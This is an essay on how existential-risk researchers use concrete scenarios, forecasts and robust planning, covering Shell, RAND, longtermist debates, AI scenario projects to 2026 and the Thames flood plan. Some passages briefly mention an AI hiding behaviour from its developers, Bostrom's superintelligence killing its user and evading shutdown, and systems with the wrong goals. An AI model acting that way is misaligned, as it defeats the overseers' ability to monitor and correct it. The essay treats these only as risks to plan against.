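# Concrete scenarios versus general arguments in long-term planning for existential risk

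## What a scenario is and what it is for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). A risk is existential if the bad outcome would end all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, and neither would a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, because humanity could recover from either.

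Much of the support for work on these risks comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority now. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, their history of the field, connect longtermism with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value, and so builds in utilitarian and longtermist ethics that most people do not share. Their objection is about which outcomes count. Describing how an outcome could come about is a separate problem, which arises even when the outcome is simply extinction.

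People who work on existential risk have to plan for events that have never happened, and they disagree about how concretely to describe them. Some want to write the future out step by step. Others argue that a detailed story is almost certainly wrong, and that general arguments with rough probabilities are enough to show what matters. Some planners would rather prepare for several futures at once, and some sceptics will not believe in a risk until somebody explains the mechanism.

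### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is a description of how events could unfold from the present, with a cause for each step. The American strategist Herman Kahn used the word in a similar sense in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), where he described "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged".

Later writers used the term more loosely. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, planners at Shell and General Electric in the 1970s began to use "scenario" for a future state of affairs, regardless of the steps that led to it. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) shows the change in a word count of 77 published definitions. "Future" was the most common term with 85 uses, far ahead of "description", "possible", "plausible" and "story". Neither "cause" nor "probable" was among the 26 most common terms. This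 is partly because the sample leans towards a school of planners who value plausibility over probability. Still, someone who asks for "scenarios" may get a description of 2060 without the steps that lead to it, and the dispute about existential risk is mostly about those steps.

Unlike a forecast, which states how probable an outcome is and can be scored later, a scenario need not include a probability.

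A plan differs from a scenario in having a goal. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, formally defines a plan as a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₘ⟩ in which each action is possible in the situation left by the previous one, and the last produces a situation that satisfies the goal. To generate scenarios with the same method, the paper drops the goal, so that any end state will do, and limits the number of steps. The method also needs rules that cover the whole sequence. In the paper's simplified oil-crisis example, a united cartel can impose an embargo, and a united cartel can later split. A story in which the split cartel goes on enforcing the embargo makes no sense, but checking the steps one at a time would miss this because each step is possible when it happens.

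The steps of a scenario form a causal chain. In Beard and Torres's example, a nuclear war starts firestorms, the firestorms put soot into the stratosphere, and the soot causes famine. A critic can accept that cities would burn and still doubt that enough soot would reach the stratosphere. Anyone who wants to prevent the famine can look for the easiest link to break. Beard and Torres add that this works only when few pathways lead to the disaster and analysts can model them simply, which limits its use for risks that involve politics or whole economies.

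### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants to answer. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", exploratory ones "What can happen?", and normative ones "How can a specific target be reached?" For pandemics, a predictive scenario might extend current trends in air travel to estimate how fast a new virus would spread in 2035. An exploratory one might follow an outbreak that starts during a war, when governments have stopped sharing data. A normative one would start from a world in which every large city detects new viruses within a week, and work back to what has to happen first.

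The three scenarios can fail in different ways. The predictive scenario was wrong if the virus spreads at half the predicted speed. The exploratory scenario may have been worth writing even if the wartime outbreak never occurs, provided it was plausible and taught health officials something. The normative scenario fails if its steps would not lead to the target.

Much of the argument over concreteness comes from confusing these types. The objection that a story almost certainly won't happen is serious for a prediction but nearly irrelevant to an exploration. An author can also make the opposite mistake by calling a story exploratory and then building a budget around its dates, which treats it as a prediction. Börjeson and colleagues note that one study can contain several types, and that Kahn would have refused to call a prediction a scenario.

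### One example at four levels of detail

The specificity of a description is how much it states about who acts, when, why, and what follows. Asteroids make a convenient example because the physics is fairly simple. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an asteroid would probably have to be more than 1 km across to cause human extinction, and more likely 3 to 10 km, and that a body of 1 km or more hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. He thought that with enough warning, people would have a good chance of diverting one with a nuclear bomb. The goals, dates and probabilities below are fictional.

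The assurance that humanity will handle asteroids contains almost nothing to check. It specifies no date, actor or asteroid size, and only a catastrophic impact could refute it.

One goal might be that by 2050, space agencies will be able to deflect any asteroid wider than 1 km, given ten years' warning. In 2050, people can check whether the capability exists. They can also ask today whether it is the right goal, since a comet from the outer solar system might give much less than ten years' warning. But they cannot examine how the agencies would reach the goal, because it doesn't include the steps.

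A dated sequence of events splits a plan into separate claims, which different experts can challenge. Suppose that in 2041 a survey telescope finds a 2 km asteroid on course to strike in 2056. In 2043 the governments that own heavy rockets agree on a mission. It launches in 2048, and in 2050 a nuclear explosion beside the asteroid shifts its path enough to make it miss. An astronomer might ask whether the telescope would spot an asteroid approaching from the direction of the Sun. A diplomat will worry about whether governments could agree by 2043, and about who has the authority to send a nuclear weapon into space. An engineer may doubt that five years is long enough to build and test the craft. The plan also depends on having fifteen years of warning, since its steps would not fit into three. This is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the whole plan fails if the assumption is wrong.

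Last, put a probability on each step, on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded: 0.9 for detection in time, 0.8 for a decision to act, 0.7 for a successful deflection. The chance that all three happen is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

Two people who disagree about the total can now find out where they disagree. They can also see where effort would help. Perfect detection would raise the total only to 0.56, while perfect deflection would raise it to 0.72.

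The 0.504 is the chance that this particular route works. The chance that humanity survives is higher, because a second mission might succeed where the first failed. Large impacts are also too rare for anyone to build up a track record of predicting the final outcome, so forecasters can only test themselves on the early steps, such as whether the telescope opens on time.

Each detail added to a scenario gives it another way to be wrong, and a chain of steps can never be more probable than its least probable step.

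### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is its average result, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A vaccine project with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 50,000 lives, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 500 lives, which is higher than that of a clinic certain to save 400.

Longtermist priorities have often rested on calculations of this kind, with far larger numbers. Beard and Torres cite an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that if humanity lasts another 10 million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people could be born. On that figure, an action that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives in expectation. The calculation requires an estimate of how much the action lowers the risk, but no account of how it does so. People who favour general arguments see this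 as a strength, because the conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the details, while those who want scenarios object that the one-in-a-million figure needs a basis.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 report from the American research institute RAND, raises a related difficulty for public policy. Weighting futures by their probability makes sense for short-term problems, when analysts have a solid basis for limiting the possibilities and estimating their chances. They have no such basis for a century ahead, and rival parties will tend to pick whichever probabilities support the policy they already wanted. RAND proposed looking for policies that hold up across many futures. This approach suits what RAND calls deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot settle on the right model or the right probabilities.

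### From RAND to existential risk

Scenario writing as a research method dates from the 1950s, when Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. The name came from the film business. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland relay, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the older Hollywood term "scenario" because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn liked that the word emphasized making up a story over forecasting.

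No one had ever fought a war with hydrogen bombs on both sides, so strategists had no cases to study, and Kahn offered scenarios as artificial case histories to fill part of the gap. He answered the complaint that any particular set of details is arbitrary by arguing that even a few arbitrary cases would force analysts to face dynamics they can avoid in abstract discussion. He observed that analysts tend to work through no cases at all, because no single one seems especially worth the effort. He insisted that a scenario was not a prediction, and thought errors in the details could be of secondary importance for some purposes.

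His colleagues' attempts at prediction show why he was careful. In 1964 RAND polled a panel of experts about the future. It later checked eight specific projections for the year 2000 and found that seven had failed, including mining on the Moon and control of regional weather.

Scenario planning means preparing for several contrasting futures instead of predicting one. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. In 1965 Shell introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead. That same year it also assigned a planner at its London headquarters, Ted Newland, to think about the future (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013, *Living in the Futures*). Pierre Wack, who joined Newland from Shell's French company, later published the best-known account of what followed.

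The early scenarios were not much use. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes a French trial that combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the regulation of oil, to produce four futures. These did not help managers make decisions. A later set for the whole company was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but it did not help them decide either.

The planners made progress when they considered the motives of the oil-producing countries. For each country, they asked how much oil it had left and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue. The states with enough oil to meet the West's growing demand therefore had little reason to pump it, since oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. In September 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's top managers with six scenarios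 in two families. One family included an oil supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow be available.

The planners then spelled out what that "somehow" would require, and called one version the "three-miracles" scenario. First, exploration would have to succeed in every oil region at once, although Shell's own staff gave each region only a 30% chance. Second, the producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. Third, because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, serious accident or unexpected peak in demand. Much of Shell's business-as-usual thinking depended on a future like this, and Wack credits the list of miracles with making managers see how large the coming change would be.

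The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in Shell's scenario, which had the mechanism largely right. But Wack reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on them. Wack ran the scenario team, and his account has been the method's showpiece ever since. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran and give a less favourable account. They report that senior managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company came close to shutting the operation down at least three times.

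Research on existential risk developed separately. Nuclear scientists had been warning of human extinction since the 1940s and 1950s, but Beard and Torres date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and from about 2009 effective altruism brought the field many more people and much more support.

The subtitle of Bostrom's paper refers to "human extinction scenarios", but few of its entries are scenarios in Kahn's sense. Most are short descriptions of types of disaster, without actors or dates. In the entry on badly programmed superintelligence, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom states the danger with a condition, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Kahn would have wanted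 that assumption spelled out, including who built the machine, what it controlled at the start and why nobody managed to switch it off. This detail might expose a gap in the argument, but it might equally add guesses to a point that was already clear enough.

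## The charge that longtermists do not plan, and the replies

Eighteen years after Bostrom's paper, Sam Hilton, a British policy adviser who had worked at the Treasury, complained that longtermists still had little to offer on who should do what, and when. Hilton posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as weeatquince (2020). In *How to think about an uncertain future*, he listed eight mistakes he thought longtermists were making.

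The chief mistake was relying on expected-value calculations to make decisions. Hilton thought these worked well for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them, but that for the far future they gave a false impression of precision and distracted people from better methods. He accepted expected value as the ideal aim of a decision and objected only to using the calculation to reach one.

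Several of the other mistakes follow from this. People who trust such calculations may put too much into one specific risk and neglect unknown risks that the calculations leave out. They spend time estimating how many stars humans might settle, when a rough sense that the future is big would do. They overrate forecasting and worry about puzzles that, in Hilton's view, trouble only people who use a single decision tool. One is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause infinite suffering unless you hand over your wallet, and the tiny chance that he can do it outweighs everything else. Hilton's remaining complaints were that longtermists did not prepare for the world to change, were too sure of their ranking of causes, and did not learn from other people who plan under uncertainty.

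Hilton was referring to military planners around RAND and risk managers in industry, who he said had moved away from basing decisions on predicted probabilities. Almost a year after the post appeared, a commenter, Linch, asked what evidence there was that the American military was any good at this. Hilton answered that he had no historical evidence that the methods had worked. He thought the theoretical case was strong and had been impressed by some of the people, but called the evidence "pretty weak" overall. Another commenter, Nuño Sempere, suggested that professionals might give up forecasts because someone who makes none can't be proved wrong. Two months later Sempere was less sure of this, because he had found that an expected-value calculation for one charity produced mostly noise.

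Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Hilton was attacking a "straw longtermist". Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of the field, had publicly argued against following explicit calculations wherever they led. A commenter who went through the literature found that some but not all of the arguments relied on such calculations. Hilton admitted that his main accusation was based on vague experience, so it was never properly tested. Shah also defended a report on long-run economic growth that Hilton considered of little use. He argued that if its author had found explosive growth this century very unlikely, AI would have looked much less urgent, and Open Philanthropy could have moved money to other areas such as protection against pandemics.

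Shah's reply did help Hilton on plans, though. Hilton had misread Shah as saying that longtermists already had concrete plans for more than 30 years ahead, and found this baffling. He wrote that he would be thrilled to have a concrete plan for five years; at the time he had one for about two.

### What Hilton went looking for

In October 2021, Hilton restated the argument more calmly in *A practical guide to long-term planning*, again published as weeatquince (2021). He had spent two years researching long-term decisions and advising government officials on them, and had come to expect officials to agree on a vision, set targets 10 to 30 years ahead, and add detail as the dates get closer. Britain, for example, has a target of net zero emissions by 2050, interim targets 5 to 15 years ahead, and policies meant to meet those.

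In the summer of 2020 he read widely in longtermist research and, apart from work on forecasting, found hardly anyone setting out a vision, planning in stages, exploring different futures within the next 100 years, developing scenarios or identifying critical assumptions. He found plenty of work on the future more than 1,000 years away, and in a footnote he asked readers, apparently in earnest, to explain what it was for. He thought that once people know the future might be very big, they know enough about it for any practical decision.

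Hilton had read that businesses and governments almost never set targets more than about 30 years ahead, and he took this as evidence of how far ahead it is possible to plan. He wrote that a billion-year plan would be practically indistinguishable from a 1,000-year plan, and concluded that longtermists, too, should aim to be in a good position in about 30 years. Jack Malde, who had commented on a draft, objected that people can affect events much further off, for instance by saving money for later generations to spend. Hilton agreed, but thought they would still do this by planning in shorter steps.

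Hilton offered eight possible explanations for the gap and expected some truth in all of them. Researchers might have had other goals. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, for example, aimed to promote this kind of research among academics, not to write plans. Academic work is slow, and philosophers were still examining whether the planners' methods were sound. The community was young, with few people trying to change policy. Longtermists who expect the best opportunities to come much later might see no hurry. Hilton might have been unlucky in what he read. He might also have been wrong about method, because practitioners may forecast too little. Finally, the researchers might have been wrong to neglect planning. Hilton noted that people in the field had begun to call the lack of intermediate goals a bottleneck.

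The last possibility was that the work existed but was private, perhaps because spreading true information could cause harm (an information hazard). An Open Philanthropy staff member had suggested this. If so, the researchers were planning, but outsiders couldn't tell a secret plan from no plan, or examine the assumptions it depended on. Hilton asked organizations to publish their strategies when they had little reason to keep them secret.

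He also complained from personal experience. Researchers had rejected his suggestions for practical work as intractable, and an academic at one longtermist organization told him that senior staff discouraged studying existing practice. These are anecdotes, and he acknowledged that he saw only a small and mostly British part of the community.

### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, replied under Hilton's post four days after it appeared. He thought he and Hilton were talking about different things. Longtermists, he wrote, mainly use their concern for the long term to choose which problems to work on. They first identify existential risk as especially important, then use some further evidence to identify particular risks, or factors that make them worse. Ord considered these problems far more important than the typical one, so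 he thought choosing them was already a big win. Hilton was describing a process that starts from any area of policy and looks for better ways to reach its long-term goals.

Ord compared this with cost-effectiveness, which a donor can use to choose a cause or to get more out of the cause she already supports. He thought that a lot of the advantage came from choosing the cause, and that the same was true of longtermism.

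Ord accepted that the two approaches sometimes overlap. A longtermist might work on nuclear disarmament by pursuing a short-term goal, such as restoring the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that had lapsed under President Trump, but somebody who wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons over the rest of the century would need a long-term plan. He expected longtermists to benefit more than the average person from advances in planning, but thought they could often make large gains without it.

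To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an hour of work on risk A does 100 times as much good as an hour on problem B, and that good planning doubles the value of either. Someone who works on A without planning then does 50 times as much good as someone who works on B and plans well. But the figure of 100 assumes that people working on A do something useful. Someone who picks A with no idea how to reduce it may achieve nothing, or make it worse.

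Hilton mostly agreed with Ord. He put the questions that altruists ask on a scale:

ethics → worldview → cause → intervention → charity → plan

Longtermist philosophy is best for questions near the start of the scale, and planning methods are best near the end. The disagreement was about where to switch from one to the other. Hilton read Ord as reserving planning methods for the last few steps, but Hilton thought they already helped with the choice of cause. He regularly had to decide whether to talk to politicians about AI, biological threats or better institutions. For this he wanted scenarios, studies of where society is vulnerable, and estimates of existential risk over short periods more than he wanted further work on whether longtermism is true.

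Hilton also asked what Ord meant by "gains". Philosophers can make progress in ethics without a plan, but Hilton thought lowering the chance of catastrophe required one, except where the solution is mainly technical.

Malde sided with Ord and asked, as an example, what the 30-year vision would be for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend. Malde also asked what was wrong with the existing approach of warning important people, doing technical research and getting people into influential positions. Hilton answered the question about the vision with a link to some examples. He agreed entirely that people should test his methods on real problems before accepting them. He also conceded that planning methods would probably not lead to drastically different views about which risks matter, although he expected more attention to unforeseen ones. This concession helps Ord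 a good deal, because if planners and philosophers would choose much the same risks, the case for scenarios has to rest mostly on what people do after they have chosen.

### Criticism from inside the field

Hilton was looking at academic research from outside. Cremer and Kemp, whose paper circulated in 2021, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They too objected to expected-value calculations, arguing that the field uses them where they are hardest to apply, with probabilities that are low and highly uncertain. One of their examples was Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, which newspapers had widely repeated. They could see no way to evaluate its accuracy, and worried that lay readers would take any number as a sign of scientific credibility.

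They also criticized the way the field describes danger. Its best-known books go through a list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. Climate scientists and disaster planners also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and whether the response could do damage of its own. For example, a scheme to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere doesn't appear to threaten a global catastrophe by itself. But if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption stopped the scheme for a long time, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive very quickly. Assessing hazards one by one would miss this danger, which comes from the sequence of events.

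Cremer and Kemp are suspicious of stories about extinction, even though the previous point sounds like an argument for scenarios. They think the field puts speculative risks such as AI ahead of better-documented ones such as climate change partly because stories about the speculative risks seem more complete. They warn that researchers who search for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

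Hilton can be right that there are too few scenarios even if Cremer and Kemp are right that there is too much storytelling. An account of how a machine might kill everyone, like Bostrom's giant calculator, is a story about a mechanism, and it can be vivid without giving a critic any sequence of steps to check. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to start from a given state of the world, with its particular weaknesses, and trace the plausible pathways by which an event would make extinction more likely.

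Cremer and Kemp also objected that the field's leading texts rarely consider bans, because these texts tend to treat technological progress as impossible or undesirable to stop. They pointed to weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty prohibited its military use and seems to have curtailed further research. They also wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the field's recommendations, because the public would bear the risk if the experts were wrong.

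### Why there were so few stories about AI

In an online discussion in 2021, someone asked Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, why people had written so little about concrete ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Christiano wasn't sure, but offered some guesses.

He wrote that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt that it is useful and write something vaguer that may be closer to the truth. It isn't clear what anyone would do with a concrete story, and most researchers have a more specific project that excites them more. A story written in a reasonable amount of time will also look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background. Publishing such a story is demoralizing, especially if critics use the mistake to discredit the writer's general view. The work is also hard and slow. Finally, many of the people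 most interested in the future expected AI to improve so fast that there wasn't much to tell, and felt that others had already told most of it.

Of these reasons, only the near certainty of being wrong and the doubt about what scenarios are for count against writing them. The rest would keep people from writing scenarios even if scenarios were valuable. Christiano called such a story a bit of a public good, useful to sceptics and to people with many different views, and people generally produce too little of anything that takes months and mostly benefits others. He also said his doubts were about fleshing out one particular story. Someone can study a single question, such as how well humans will understand AI systems, without also having to guess everything else.

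More scenarios appeared once organizations gave teams the time to write them, which is roughly what we would expect if discouragement and the effort of writing them were a large part of the problem.

### The record to late 2026

Most of the projects below concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans.

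- 2021: Daniel Kokotajlo, later the head of the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a single story about the next five years of AI.
- October 2021: AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) began collecting short histories of the future, some of them from two small workshops.
- 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2030.
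- 2025: The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, one detailed path to superhuman AI.
- Spring 2025: A Canadian think tank and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a one-day exercise for officials, academics and business people, the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.
- July 2025: The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios with two endings each in CFG's *The future of AI*.
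- July 2025: Geopolitic.ro (2025) reported on eight RAND scenarios about AGI and the balance of power. In one of them the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.
- 2025 and 2026: RAND ran exercises about the "day after" AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, on one called "Viral Uplift".
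- July 2026: AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a recommended course of events, called Plan A.

Hilton's complaint about scenarios is out of date for AI. AI Impacts posted its project page two days after his 2021 post, and one of the project's stated aims was to check whether abstract views about AI, including hypothesized extinctions and proposed safe outcomes, have plausible concrete versions. This aim is also an answer to Christiano's doubt about the purpose of such stories.

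Work on critical assumptions has also progressed. CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. Each published scenario lists its assumptions, so a reader who rejects one can see which scenario it affects. The work took from August 2024 to April 2025, and the AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, which supports Christiano's remark about time.

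Scott Alexander, a blogger who had co-written *AI 2027*, announced Plan A in July 2026. In *Introducing Plan A*, he wrote that "nobody has a plan" in case AI turns out to be as important as he expects. He said that other people's suggestions came down to regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or reacting as things happen, and that people could not even picture what it would look like for AI to go well.

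Alexander had written some of Plan A and was recommending it, so he had reason to play down the alternatives. His complaint was about politicians and the public, not longtermists in particular, but it is close to what Hilton had said five years earlier. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) made a similar request in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, hoping to turn a polarized argument into work on concrete strategies.

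Plan A offers a vision, but not yet one that the people who would use it broadly agree on, which is what Hilton wanted. His example was Wales, which based its long-term goals on a national conversation. Plan A has six named authors, as Tremlett (2026) noted in *AI 2040*, a discussion thread about the plan.

The planning methods that Hilton recommended have not become standard either. In their review for RAND, which language models drafted and staff checked, Sarma and colleagues describe the tools for forecasting AGI as immature, but list exploratory scenarios and planning around assumptions as methods that could supplement current ones. They also explain why officials make so little use of forecasts. When officials hear that an event has a 20% chance of happening, they learn little about whether their actions would change that chance.

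Scenarios for existential risks other than AI remain scarce. Every project in the list is about AI, and even "Viral Uplift", which deals with a biological threat, belongs to a series about AGI. This community has produced nothing comparable in recent years on nuclear war or on pandemics that don't involve AI. Ord's example of a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons by the end of the century would still be a good place to start.

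Plans for more than a few decades ahead are scarce too. CFG's scenarios stop around 2029. The main story of *AI 2040* stops in 2040, and its authors moved the material on settling space to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that policymakers would find it too strange. By Hilton's standard this is no great failing, since he thought 30 years was about as far ahead as anyone could usefully set targets. He knew of an exception, the British Environment Agency's plan for managing floods on the Thames until 2100, which allows for the long horizon by leaving later officials free to change course.

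## The case for planning across several futures

Nobody knows how high the Thames will be in 2100, but London has to plan its flood defences anyway. If they are too low, parts of central London could flood, and if they are too high, the city will have wasted billions of pounds. Climate models don't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, as the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, so the planners prepared for a range of sea levels. Some people who work on existential risk want the field to do something similar. They would write out several contrasting futures and look for a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably well in many futures even if it is the best in none.

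*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of robust planning, describes an influential ranking of uncertainty by depth. At the shallow end, statistics are good enough. For example, an insurer can't tell which drivers will crash this year but knows roughly how many will. Further down, analysts can list the possible outcomes but don't understand the causes well enough to give each a probability. Below that, they have little basis even for writing scenarios, and at the bottom they don't know what they have overlooked. The deep uncertainty that RAND described covers the lower levels.

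In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued that AI is a case of this kind. In a large survey, AI experts disagreed widely and gave different answers when the wording of a question changed. Forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, although another analysis of the site's AI forecasts was more favorable. In a tournament on existential risks, specialists and people with excellent forecasting records argued for months without agreeing about AI. This is decent evidence that planners had no agreed probability to work from, but not that scenarios would have served them better. Convergence Analysis recommended scenarios as a complement to forecasting.

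### From uncertainties to scenarios

Scenario planning usually starts with critical uncertainties, which are very important questions that nobody can answer yet. The planner picks a few possible answers to each question and combines them. Two questions with two answers each give four scenarios. One example from Convergence Analysis combines three timelines for AGI (about 5 years, about 20 years, or no time soon) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios.

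Combining the answers can change which future looks better. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but if safety turns out to be easy, the earlier date could be better. Each added question multiplies the number of combinations, and Convergence Analysis estimates that people can work through them by hand for only around four to six questions. It describes one study with 14 questions and 15,116,544 combinations, which used expert forecasts to find four representative scenarios. This made the problem manageable, but the scenarios then depended on the kind of forecast the method was meant to avoid.

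The British government has followed these steps twice. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the office began in 2023 with five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that did not make sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

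The office published an updated set in June 2026. It now has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The five scenarios for 2030 are:

- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows, few organizations adopt AI, and security measures contain most of the harm.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows, but AI still displaces many workers and security measures struggle.
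- **Augmented Growth:** Progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear.
- **Transformation Economy:** Progress continues, AI does most tasks without people, and the profits go largely overseas.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks.

The scenarios assume no new policy from the British government, so that departments can test their own. Suppose a minister wants to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, job losses affect only certain sectors, and a small scheme would be enough. Retraining also works in Augmented Growth because there are new jobs to train for. In Transformation Economy, the retrained workers have few jobs to go to, and the Treasury has trouble taxing profits made abroad. The minister might keep the scheme but prepare income support that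 starts if unemployment passes a set level.

### Assumptions and simulations

In assumption-based planning, developed at RAND, planners start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions it depends on. The asteroid plan described earlier assumed fifteen years of warning. A planner would instead suppose that a telescope finds a comet only three years before impact. The spacecraft takes five years to build, so it wouldn't be ready in time, and one remedy would be to keep a finished craft in storage. The method takes little work because planners don't have to imagine a whole future, but it can't help with an assumption that nobody notices.

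Exploratory modelling uses a computer to produce far more futures than people could write. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to study whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon.

1. They built a simulation in which many different buyers choose how to use energy, and these choices affect the economy and what buyers do later.
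2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each unknown quantity. Because there were too many combinations to run, a search program picked 1,611 to represent the rest.
4. They found the five unknowns that mattered most to the decision and varied only those.
5. In each future they measured the regret of each policy, which is how far it fell short of the best policy available in that future.
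6. They searched the full range of possibilities for cases that would overturn their advice.

They found that the tax and subsidy together could work better than the tax alone if buyers had different preferences and either the new technology became much cheaper as more of it was produced or people learned about it by adopting it. This is more useful than a forecast alone, because people who disagree about subsidies can check whether buyers learn this way. However, all 1,611 futures came from the same model, and running it more times would not reveal anything its makers had left out.

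### Plans that change on the way

An adaptive plan states in advance what the planners will monitor and what would make them change course. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the Thames plan, first published in 2012, as a set of possible pathways with a framework for switching between them. The largest choice is what will succeed the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against dangerous tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials will decide by 2040 and have the successor in place by 2070. In the meantime, they check indicators every five years and review the whole plan every ten.

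The first full review shows how this works. Sea levels had risen about as fast as expected, so the 2070 date could stand, but the Barrier was closing more often, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). Frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the Barrier less reliable. The remedy in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* is to raise the defences upstream so that officials can leave the gates open for higher tides. The agency therefore moved the deadline for this work from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 and kept all options open until then, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records.

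Nobody had to predict the sea level in 2100 to make these changes. But the Thames is an easy case, since the water rises slowly and the agency can measure it. An engineered pandemic might go undetected until thousands of people were ill, and an AI system might hide the behaviour its developers were watching for. An adaptive plan for these risks needs a warning sign that appears early enough to act on.

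Most long-term plans are simpler and follow the stages that Hilton described. At Forestry England, which manages public forests, the first stage is an aim, with no set date, to have resilient and valued forests. Its plans for individual forests mostly cover ten years, though some look briefly 30 or 50 years ahead, and local staff write shorter plans to carry them out. Foresters who plant an oak that will live for centuries don't need to decide at the time who will prune it in 2090.

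Hilton took his 30-year limit on targets from a book, *The Good Ancestor*. The limit might have more to do with incentives than with foresight. Hilton noted that British ministers expect to be in power for only a year and a half to two years, and that the Treasury ignores a policy's effects after five years. He defended the limit by arguing that plans still concentrate on the next few decades even in forestry and climate policy, where people have good reasons to care about what comes later. For example, governments set climate targets for 2050 to prevent disaster in 2100.

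This is a reasonable defence, though it rests on only two policy areas. The Thames plan also set its 2070 date in 2012, 58 years ahead. The date has lasted partly because officials can move it, which suggests that planners can set targets more than 30 years ahead if they treat them as provisional.

### Choosing between plans

Once planners have a set of possible futures, they need a way to choose between plans. Suppose AI might advance slowly, advance fast or stall, and a government has three plans. Plan P sets up thorough regulation over ten years. Plan R puts nearly everything into an emergency agency that could act within months. Plan Q does some of both. The scores below are invented, and the expected values assume probabilities of 0.6 for slow, 0.2 for fast and 0.2 for stalled.

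| Plan | Slow | Fast | Stalled | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7.6 | 7 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4.0 | 7 |

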